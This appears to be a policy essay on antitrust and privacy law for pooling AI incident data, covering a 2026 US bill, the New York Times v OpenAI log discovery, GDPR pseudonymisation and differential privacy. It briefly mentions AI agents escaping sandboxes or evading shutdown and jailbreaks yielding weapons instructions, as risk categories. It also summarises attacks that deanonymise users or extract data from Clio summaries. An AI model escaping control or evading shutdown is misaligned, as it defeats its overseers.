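In 2000, the DOJ and the FTC published guidelines on how they would assess joint projects between competitors, though these did not mention AI. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026. According to Just Security, several organisations, including the research organisation RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, used the inquiry to ask for advice on AI security, but the agencies had still not issued any when the bill appeared in July.

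The National Cooperative Research and Production Act may be more useful for an ordinary data pool. It requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. Members that notify the DOJ and the FTC can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The Act's definition of a joint venture includes the "collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information". Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover AI companies that design tests together or exchange technical benchmarks.

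The guarantee applies only to companies that are making or carrying out a contract. Schnabel and Crane consider this a serious drawback, because researchers who discover an urgent threat do not have time to negotiate a contract. The restriction hardly matters for a standing pool, since its members would need a contract anyway to settle who can use the data.

The law also excludes exchanges of information about sales, prices or costs unless the venture reasonably requires them. A pool could argue that it needs usage counts to calculate failure rates. That argument is strong if only the custodian sees the counts, but much weaker if every member does.

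### What the 2026 bill would protect

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House. The sponsors wanted to do for AI threats what the 2015 Act did for cyberattacks. Their main example is distillation, for which *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) cites Anthropic's discovery of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Chinese labs had used to collect more than 16 million exchanges.

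The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* is much broader than that. It lists six covered risks, which are that an AI system could

- fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or be distilled or used by them, in a way that significantly threatens national security
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
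- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to have a significant effect on security or public health
- substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down
- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill would let two or more organisations share information about these risks, or assist each other in dealing with them, without violating antitrust law. "Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff, and the permitted purposes include testing and evaluation. A company could therefore lend a rival its test harness or contribute questions to a shared evaluation corpus. The exemption is not limited to AI developers, so deployers, researchers and a custodian could use it too.

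The companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill defines this as allowing no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action to serve another purpose, but it sets no numerical limit. If a pool held 900 reports of agents escaping their controls and 100 reports of agents getting invoices wrong, its members could not be sure that the whole pool qualified. The custodian would do better to keep the two kinds of report in separate pools with separate agreements.

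A company that receives information must use it only for a covered purpose and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. It could not, for instance, tell its sales team about a rival's security flaw. The exemption for sharing does not apply to fixing prices, dividing up or monopolising a market, organising a boycott, or exchanging price or cost information.

The bill's exclusion of boycotts could complicate its main example. Companies could tell each other about a suspected copier, but if they then agreed to cut it off, a court might call that a boycott. Each company would be safer deciding on its own whether to cut the copier off.

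The exemption is an affirmative defence, so companies that are sued must show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the bill specifies. This discourages abuse, but it would also leave companies without complete certainty that they are protected. Their lawyers would still want records of why each exchange took place, which could slow the researchers the bill is meant to help.

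The next table applies the six risks to some possible pools. The assessments are inferences from the bill's text, and a court might disagree with some of them.

| What the pool contains | Would the bill protect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that produce instructions for weapons | Yes | Weapons are a covered risk |
| Reports of agents breaking out of a sandbox | Yes | The agents have escaped their operator's control |
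| Reports of agents deleting customers' data | Sometimes | Evading a shutdown might count, but an ordinary mistake would not |
| A general safety test like AILuminate | Partly | It covers weapons, but also defamation and hate |
| Brain bleeds that AI tools missed | Probably not | One tool's errors are unlikely to disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Tests for bias in job screening | No | Bias is not a covered risk |
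| Tests of whether answers are accurate | No | Ordinary quality is not a covered risk |

Most of the failures that a bank or hospital worries about day to day are therefore outside the bill. The bill would not make pooling data on them illegal. The rule of reason would still apply, and so would the law on research ventures if the members had a contract. But the bill has no clause preserving the present legal status of other kinds of sharing, so a cautious lawyer might treat the list of six risks as the limit of what is safe.

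The bill also protects companies only from antitrust claims, not from lawsuits over harm, which McGregor thinks discourage candid reports.

The bill has made little visible progress. In late August, FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), still listed the 23 July referral to the House Judiciary Committee as the last House action. The Senate version went to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

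Supporters have also tried to add the exemption to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as essential. Latta offered an early version as an amendment in June. Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

### Agreeing to slow down

The bill's second exemption covers companies that agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI in order to reduce a covered risk. This goes much further than sharing data, because a company that receives an incident report can still release its model whenever it likes, while a joint delay removes that choice and makes customers wait.

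Before starting such a delay, the companies would have to send the head of the DOJ's antitrust division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval or have to wait for a reply. The public could not obtain the notice through a freedom of information request.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay if the companies failed to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose. Even if they proved both, the court could stop the delay if the government showed that it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, an agreement to hold back a security tool might increase those risks by leaving everyone's software exposed for longer.

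The bill's list of forbidden conduct, which includes price fixing and boycotts, applies only to the exemption for sharing information. It is strange that agreements to delay have fewer explicit limits, since they are the riskier kind of cooperation. Companies that agreed on a delay would still have to satisfy the exclusive-purpose test, which should rule out a delay designed to raise prices.

The June version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gave the government more power than the July bill does. Companies would have had to notify the FTC as well as the Attorney General, and either could have removed the exemption by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The June version also protected only the exchange of information and assistance for coordinating a delay, while the July bill protects the agreement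 itself.

Felstead uses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how current law might treat different kinds of pause. In their proposal, a developer stops work on a model that shows dangerous abilities in a test, and other developers pause similar work until someone has investigated.

If each company decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement and probably no antitrust violation. If companies sign a contract to pause together, there is a considerable risk that a court would treat it as an illegal limit on output, whatever its purpose. Hiring the same outside auditor and promising to stop when the auditor reports a failure is also risky, although objective tests and an independent auditor might persuade a court to use the rule of reason. A pause that the law requires would not violate antitrust law.

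One extra rule could move a data pool from the safer category to the dangerous one. A custodian can tell members that a model failed a test, but if the membership agreement then obliges all of them to pause, they have agreed to restrict output.

The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The claim concerns the pace of development, so even a win for the subscribers would not establish that sharing incident reports is illegal.

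The subscribers will probably need evidence of an actual agreement. Felstead points out that the Supreme Court has refused to treat companies' parallel behaviour as a violation by itself, and several executives can favour a slowdown without promising each other anything. Still, anyone looking for evidence of a secret deal would be interested in meetings where rivals discuss safety, so a pool's custodian should keep minutes and stop members from discussing prices or release dates.

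### Do companies need an exemption?

The Just Security article argues that they do, because advice from government agencies would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. It also warns that the DOJ or the FTC can take months to review a proposed project, which is too slow for a newly discovered threat. Schnabel and Crane are not neutral, since they developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which Schnabel heads and which advised the bill's sponsors and has endorsed the bill.

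The argument about speed is strong for emergency warnings but weaker for a permanent pool. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out its sharing agreement. A custodian that needs that long to negotiate with members could also submit its rules to the DOJ and wait for an answer.

In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published responses from a politically mixed group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought that advice from the agencies would help. One contributor warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another preferred advice to legislation because advice is easier to revise or withdraw when the technology changes.

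However, the Chamber had asked them about AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, not about companies that share data. Their caution about such agreements is understandable. One contributor cited a Supreme Court case in which the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on members competing on price by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The court rejected this defence. It might also reject a safety defence from AI companies that agreed on a delay, while companies that pool data can more easily argue that the pool gives customers better products without limiting anyone's freedom to compete. The responses are therefore only weak evidence against an exemption for sharing.

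Other critics distrust the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" in their subtitle. The bill itself gives grounds for suspicion, since it does not require a group that uses the exemption to admit smaller developers. The largest companies could share their best defences only among themselves, leaving everyone else more exposed to attack and giving large customers a reason to avoid the smaller firms. The European judges dealt with this risk by making fair access a condition. Congress could do the same, with an exception for companies that cannot keep dangerous material secure.

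It is also hard to tell how much sharing antitrust law prevents. Schnabel and Crane report that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' concerns in private, and Meserole told Congress that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. But the same companies have exchanged jailbreaks since 2025, and OpenAI has said that it needs no waiver for its safety work with Anthropic and Google. A company that would rather hide its failures can also use antitrust law as an excuse.

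Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which supports the bill, said that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent" (Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026)). Congress could test whether legal risk is what keeps companies from sharing by passing the exemption for sharing without the one for joint delays. If the companies still shared very little, the law was probably not the main obstacle.

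## Privacy and the pooling of real conversations

A data pool that satisfies antitrust law may still violate the privacy of the people whose words it contains. This matters most for deployment logs, because people tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships. A copyright dispute has shown how US courts treat a large store of such conversations.

### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

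The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. In May 2024 the Times and other news publishers asked for the ChatGPT logs related to their content, hoping to show that the chatbot copied their articles. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), the company compresses old conversations, so it would have had to decompress billions of them to find every mention of the Times. So the two sides agreed to use a sample. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and then accepted 20 million.

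OpenAI began removing identifying details from the sample in August 2025. In October the publishers asked for the whole sample, but OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations connected with their articles. The publishers estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of the total, or 200 to 1,200 conversations. OpenAI argued that the rest were irrelevant and private, since people use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters or ask about their immigration status.

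Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that conversations without any of the publishers' content could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Wang thought users were protected well enough because the parties had cut tens of billions of logs to 20 million, OpenAI had de-identified them, and a protective order limited their use.

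The protective order bars anyone with access from disclosing the data without permission or using it commercially. Only the publishers' lawyers and expert analysts may see the conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025). They can search the logs but cannot copy or print unrelated material, as Belanger (2026) reports in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

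The parties then disputed the de-identification. According to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026), Wang called the amount OpenAI had removed "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work and remove less. A pool's custodian would face the same trade-off between privacy and usefulness, because the details that identify a user are often the ones that explain what went wrong.

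In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they predate OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles.

The publishers have called OpenAI's privacy argument a pretext, and in July 2026 they asked the court to penalise the company for hiding evidence. They allege that OpenAI already had about 78 million anonymised conversations and used them internally to check for copying (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (Associated Press, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI clearly benefits from keeping evidence from its opponents, but the risk to users may still be real.

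The sample also worked well for measuring a rare failure. OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The experts for the Times and the Daily News group put the rate at 1.1 per million. With access to the same logs, the two sides nearly agreed on how often the failure occurs, though they still disagree about what it means. Stein had not yet ruled on fair use in November 2026, as Hendrix (2026) explains in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

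The main lesson for a data pool is that a court can order a company to hand over stored conversations even if the users have nothing to do with the case. One such order can also lead to others. After the publishers won theirs, Wang told OpenAI to give the same 20 million logs to the authors suing it in a related case, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025). A pool would make such demands easier, because a plaintiff could go to one custodian instead of ten companies. The antitrust bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would not prevent these demands.

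A custodian can reduce the risk by collecting less data and deleting it sooner. But early deletion destroys evidence that testers may need, as happened in the FAMOS trial of X-ray monitoring. A court can also prevent deletion. Earlier in the copyright case, the court made OpenAI preserve conversations that users had deleted.

### Why removing names is not enough

Software can find many direct identifiers. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, masks names, addresses, account numbers and private dates, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI’s New Privacy Filter* (2026). Clues that identify someone only in combination are much harder to remove. For example, a user who mentions teaching music in a small town, having twins and recovering from a rare illness may be the only person who fits all three facts, even though each fits many people.

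In 2006, AOL published about 20 million web searches with numbers in place of users' names. Reporters from The New York Times soon identified one woman from her searches. Chatbot conversations usually reveal more than searches, because people explain their circumstances to get a better answer.

Researchers have released large collections of real conversations. WildChat contains conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations, mostly from the site that became Chatbot Arena. Both teams tried to remove personal details before release. In 2024, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found identifying information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests in WildChat. People paste whole letters or files into these requests, including other people's details. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers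 20 Million Private Chats*, an article on the technology site Techdirt, cites similar evidence from 1,000 leaked ChatGPT conversations, which included names, addresses and ID numbers.

AI has also made it easier to connect clues about who someone is. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and asked it to identify people from pseudonymous profiles and conversations. They also built a method for matching people across two databases. A language model first extracts clues about each person, such as their job and interests. Software then finds people with similar clues in the other database, and a model examines the best candidates and rejects poor matches.

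The agent identified users of the technology forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic Interviewer, a published set of interviews about how professionals use AI. Lermen and colleagues report that it matched work that would take a human investigator hours, and that it had high precision, meaning it was usually right when it named someone. It could have high precision and still fail to identify most participants. A request for a dinner recipe would also be much harder to trace than an interview in which someone discusses their work at length.

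But a pool can expose someone even if no single conversation does, because one user's conversations may share a writing style or a project. The benchmark in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tests for this with real conversations. It excludes file paths, web addresses and mentions of users' GitHub names. It also excludes non-English conversations from one collection, because so few people had written in other languages that the language alone could identify them.

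These results matter more for a pool than for the Times case. A former FTC privacy lawyer told Bloomberg Law that re-identification is a real worry in general but that the publishers' lawyers were unlikely to try it. The operators of a pool open to hundreds of companies could not assume the same of everyone with access. Publishing the conversations would be riskier still, because they could not be withdrawn once people had better tools for re-identification.

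### European rules on purpose and coded data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must collect personal data for a specific purpose and generally may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Whether a new purpose is compatible depends on its connection to the original one, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences for people and the safeguards. The law is more lenient about statistics and scientific research if the company protects the data properly.

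A developer that studies conversations to find its own chatbot's mistakes is using them for something close to their original purpose, which was to provide a working chatbot. Sending the same conversations to competitors is harder to justify. A pool's agreement should therefore let members use the data only for testing, not for advertising or training unrelated products. Even then, the developer needs a legal basis for sharing, and stricter rules apply to conversations about health, religion or politics.

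The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so whether it covers coded data depends on whether that data still counts as personal. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this question in September 2025 in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy at EU institutions, and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks.

After the Single Resolution Board (SRB) wound up Banco Popular Español in 2017, it had to decide whether former shareholders and creditors deserved compensation. It asked for their comments, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could connect the codes to names. Some people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments, and the European Data Protection Supervisor agreed. A lower EU court partly annulled the Supervisor's decision,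 but the Court of Justice overturned the lower court's judgment.

As Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises it, the judgment made three main points:

- people's opinions are information about them
- coded data may be personal for the organisation that sends it but not for one that receives it
- the duty to inform people applies when the organisation collects the data.

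Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) adds that courts must judge the last duty from the sender's point of view. The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data the same way, so the reasoning also applies to private companies.

If a developer replaces account names with codes before sending logs to a custodian, the data remain personal for the developer, because it can still connect the codes to users. It must therefore tell users about the custodian when it collects their conversations. The same data may be anonymous for the custodian if the custodian has no realistic way to identify anyone.

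The ruling will probably help pools of figures more than pools of text. A custodian that receives "account 4821, 16 sessions, one failure" would have difficulty identifying the person. If it receives the 16 conversations, an AI agent with web access might identify the person from them, and as such agents improve, it becomes harder to argue that the custodian lacks the means to do so.

### Conversations that belong to businesses

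The Times order covered consumer conversations. Business conversations raise a further problem because the customer's contract often requires the developer to keep them confidential. Under the GDPR, a developer that processes data on a bank's behalf may generally use it only as the bank instructs. Consumer terms that allow testing would not permit the developer to send the bank's logs to a pool.

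Removing names does little to protect trade secrets, because an unreleased product design is just as valuable to a rival without the engineer's name on it. US and EU law protect a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a business that let its AI supplier share such material widely might lose that protection. Agents increase the risk of exposure because their logs can include files and emails from people who never used the AI system.

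Even the Times has claimed legal protection for its own chatbot logs. OpenAI pointed out that the newspaper had invoked reporters' privilege, which protects confidential sources, over records from a tool called ChatExplorer.

It would often be simpler for the business to contribute. A bank can decide which of its agent's failures to report, remove its own secrets and check its contracts with customers. A pool could also offer standard contract terms that let developers share failure counts but not text, so they would not have to negotiate an exception with every customer.

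### Testing without handing over the text

Developers already use real conversations to test their own systems, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI. This avoids sending text to competitors, but users may still object. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that reviewers at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Many users who object to contractors reading their conversations would presumably also object to companies pooling them.

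One alternative is to share machine-written summaries, such as those Anthropic's Clio produces from conversations with its chatbot Claude. A model first describes each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar descriptions and discards small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. A model summarises each remaining group, and another checks the summaries for personal information and rates their privacy from 1 to 5.

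Anthropic's researchers tested Clio on invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. *Clio* (2024) reports regular privacy audits but acknowledges that personal details could survive if several stages fail in the same way. That is plausible because more than one stage relies largely on language models, which may miss the same personal detail.

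*CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack that extracts private information from Clio's output. A minimum group size can fail to protect against this kind of attack. With a minimum of 50, an attacker could use 49 accounts to send conversations resembling a target's. The target's conversation could then bring the group to 50, and the summary might reveal something about it. Requiring a minimum number of users would not prevent this if the attacker could open enough accounts.

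Clio is also badly suited to finding rare failures. A topic that comes up in thousands of conversations will appear in its summaries, but a dangerous mistake that happened five times may be in a group that the software discards.

Companies could instead share synthetic conversations, which a model writes to resemble real ones. These could make good test inputs, but the model might copy a real user's details or leave out the odd wording that caused a failure. Synthetic conversations also cannot show how often a failure happens unless someone has already counted the real cases.

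Analysts could instead read the original text in a secure workspace like those of the clinical trial repositories. The publishers have similar access to OpenAI's logs. Analysts could then notice failures nobody has defined, as Le Noury and colleagues did with Study 329. But copying many companies' conversations into one workspace would still create a store that courts could demand and thieves could target, as hackers did at Equifax.

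Running the test inside each company avoids creating a central store of conversations. The custodian sends every member the same program, which searches the member's logs for a known failure and returns only the number of cases and sessions. As in federated learning, the text stays where it is. A plaintiff could still demand each company's logs, but could do that even if the pool didn't exist.

This approach is weak because a company might run the program only on logs from its best-behaved customers. An independent auditor could check which logs the company searched and secretly insert 50 invented failures. If the program found 40 of them, it would probably be missing about a fifth of similar real failures, and the custodian could adjust the count. If it found none, the company might not have searched the logs containing them.

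### How differential privacy works

Even a count can reveal something about a person. Suppose pooled data show that six users at a small clinic asked a chatbot about suicide, and a week later, after one more employee starts using the chatbot, the count rises to seven. A colleague who knows about the new user can guess that this person asked.

Differential privacy prevents such inferences by adding random noise to published figures. It guarantees that any result is almost as likely without a given person's data as with it. If *D* is the full dataset and *D′* is the same dataset without one person, then for every possible set of results *S*

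P(result in *S* with *D*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result in *S* with *D′*)

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. With ε = 1, including one person can change the probability of a result by at most a factor of about 2.7.

The amount of noise depends on how much one person could change the figure. If each person can add at most *k* records to a count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and equal tails on either side. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of the noise, is

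√2 × *k* / ε

With ε = 1 and one record per person, this is about 1.4. If each person may have up to 20 records, it rises to about 28, because the noise must be large enough to hide all 20. The table shows the range that would contain the published figure 95% of the time.

| True number of failures | Up to one record per person | Up to 20 records per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 to 3 | −60 to 60 |
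| 5 | 2 to 8 | −55 to 65 |
| 24 | 21 to 27 | −36 to 84 |
| 5,000 | 4,997 to 5,003 | 4,940 to 5,060 |

Noise with a standard deviation of 28 hardly matters for a failure seen 5,000 times, because that count would vary by about 70 between samples by chance. But the same noise hides a failure seen five times, since the published figure would be five or more about 39% of the time even if the failure had never happened. The noise would also hide the 24 cases of copying that OpenAI's expert found.

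A custodian could reduce the noise by counting each person at most once. This would undercount failures that repeatedly affect the same person. It is also difficult across companies, because the custodian may not know that two accounts belong to one user. If ten companies each counted a person once, someone with an account at all ten could still add ten records, so the standard deviation of the noise would be about 14.

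The noise also grows with the number of figures published. If one person's data could affect 100 counts and the total ε had to stay at 1, the simplest approach would be to give each count an ε of 0.01. Even with one record per person, the noise in each count would then have a standard deviation of about 141. A custodian that published monthly counts for many kinds of failure would quickly face this problem.

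### Why the cost falls on rare failures

Companies need a pool mainly to find failures that are too rare to show up in their own logs. Suppose a pool contains 20 million sessions, 500,000 of them from one company, and all the companies' systems fail at the same rate. If a failure occurs 5,000 times in the pool, about 125 of those will be in that company's sessions, so it could find the failure on its own. If a failure occurs only five times in the pool, the company has about a 12% chance of seeing it at all. Differential privacy preserves large counts like the first but hides small ones like the second, which are the ones companies most need from a pool.

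More data helps because the number of failures grows while the noise stays the same, as long as the limit on each person's contribution doesn't change. If ten companies each saw a failure five times, and each counted a person at most once, the published total would usually be between 20 and 80. That is enough to show the failure is real, but not to measure its rate accurately.

A larger ε would also reduce the noise, but it would weaken the privacy guarantee, and people affected by a rare failure are often the easiest to identify. A chatbot's mistake about an unusual illness may involve only a few patients, whose doctors or relatives could recognise them from a short description.

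A pool could use differential privacy for routine failure rates. For a rare failure, staff at the company where it occurred could read the original conversation and build a test with the same fault but a different person, place and task. The pool could share that test without publishing the conversation or an exact count. Differential privacy would not protect the original user in this case, so someone would have to check that the test does not describe that user.
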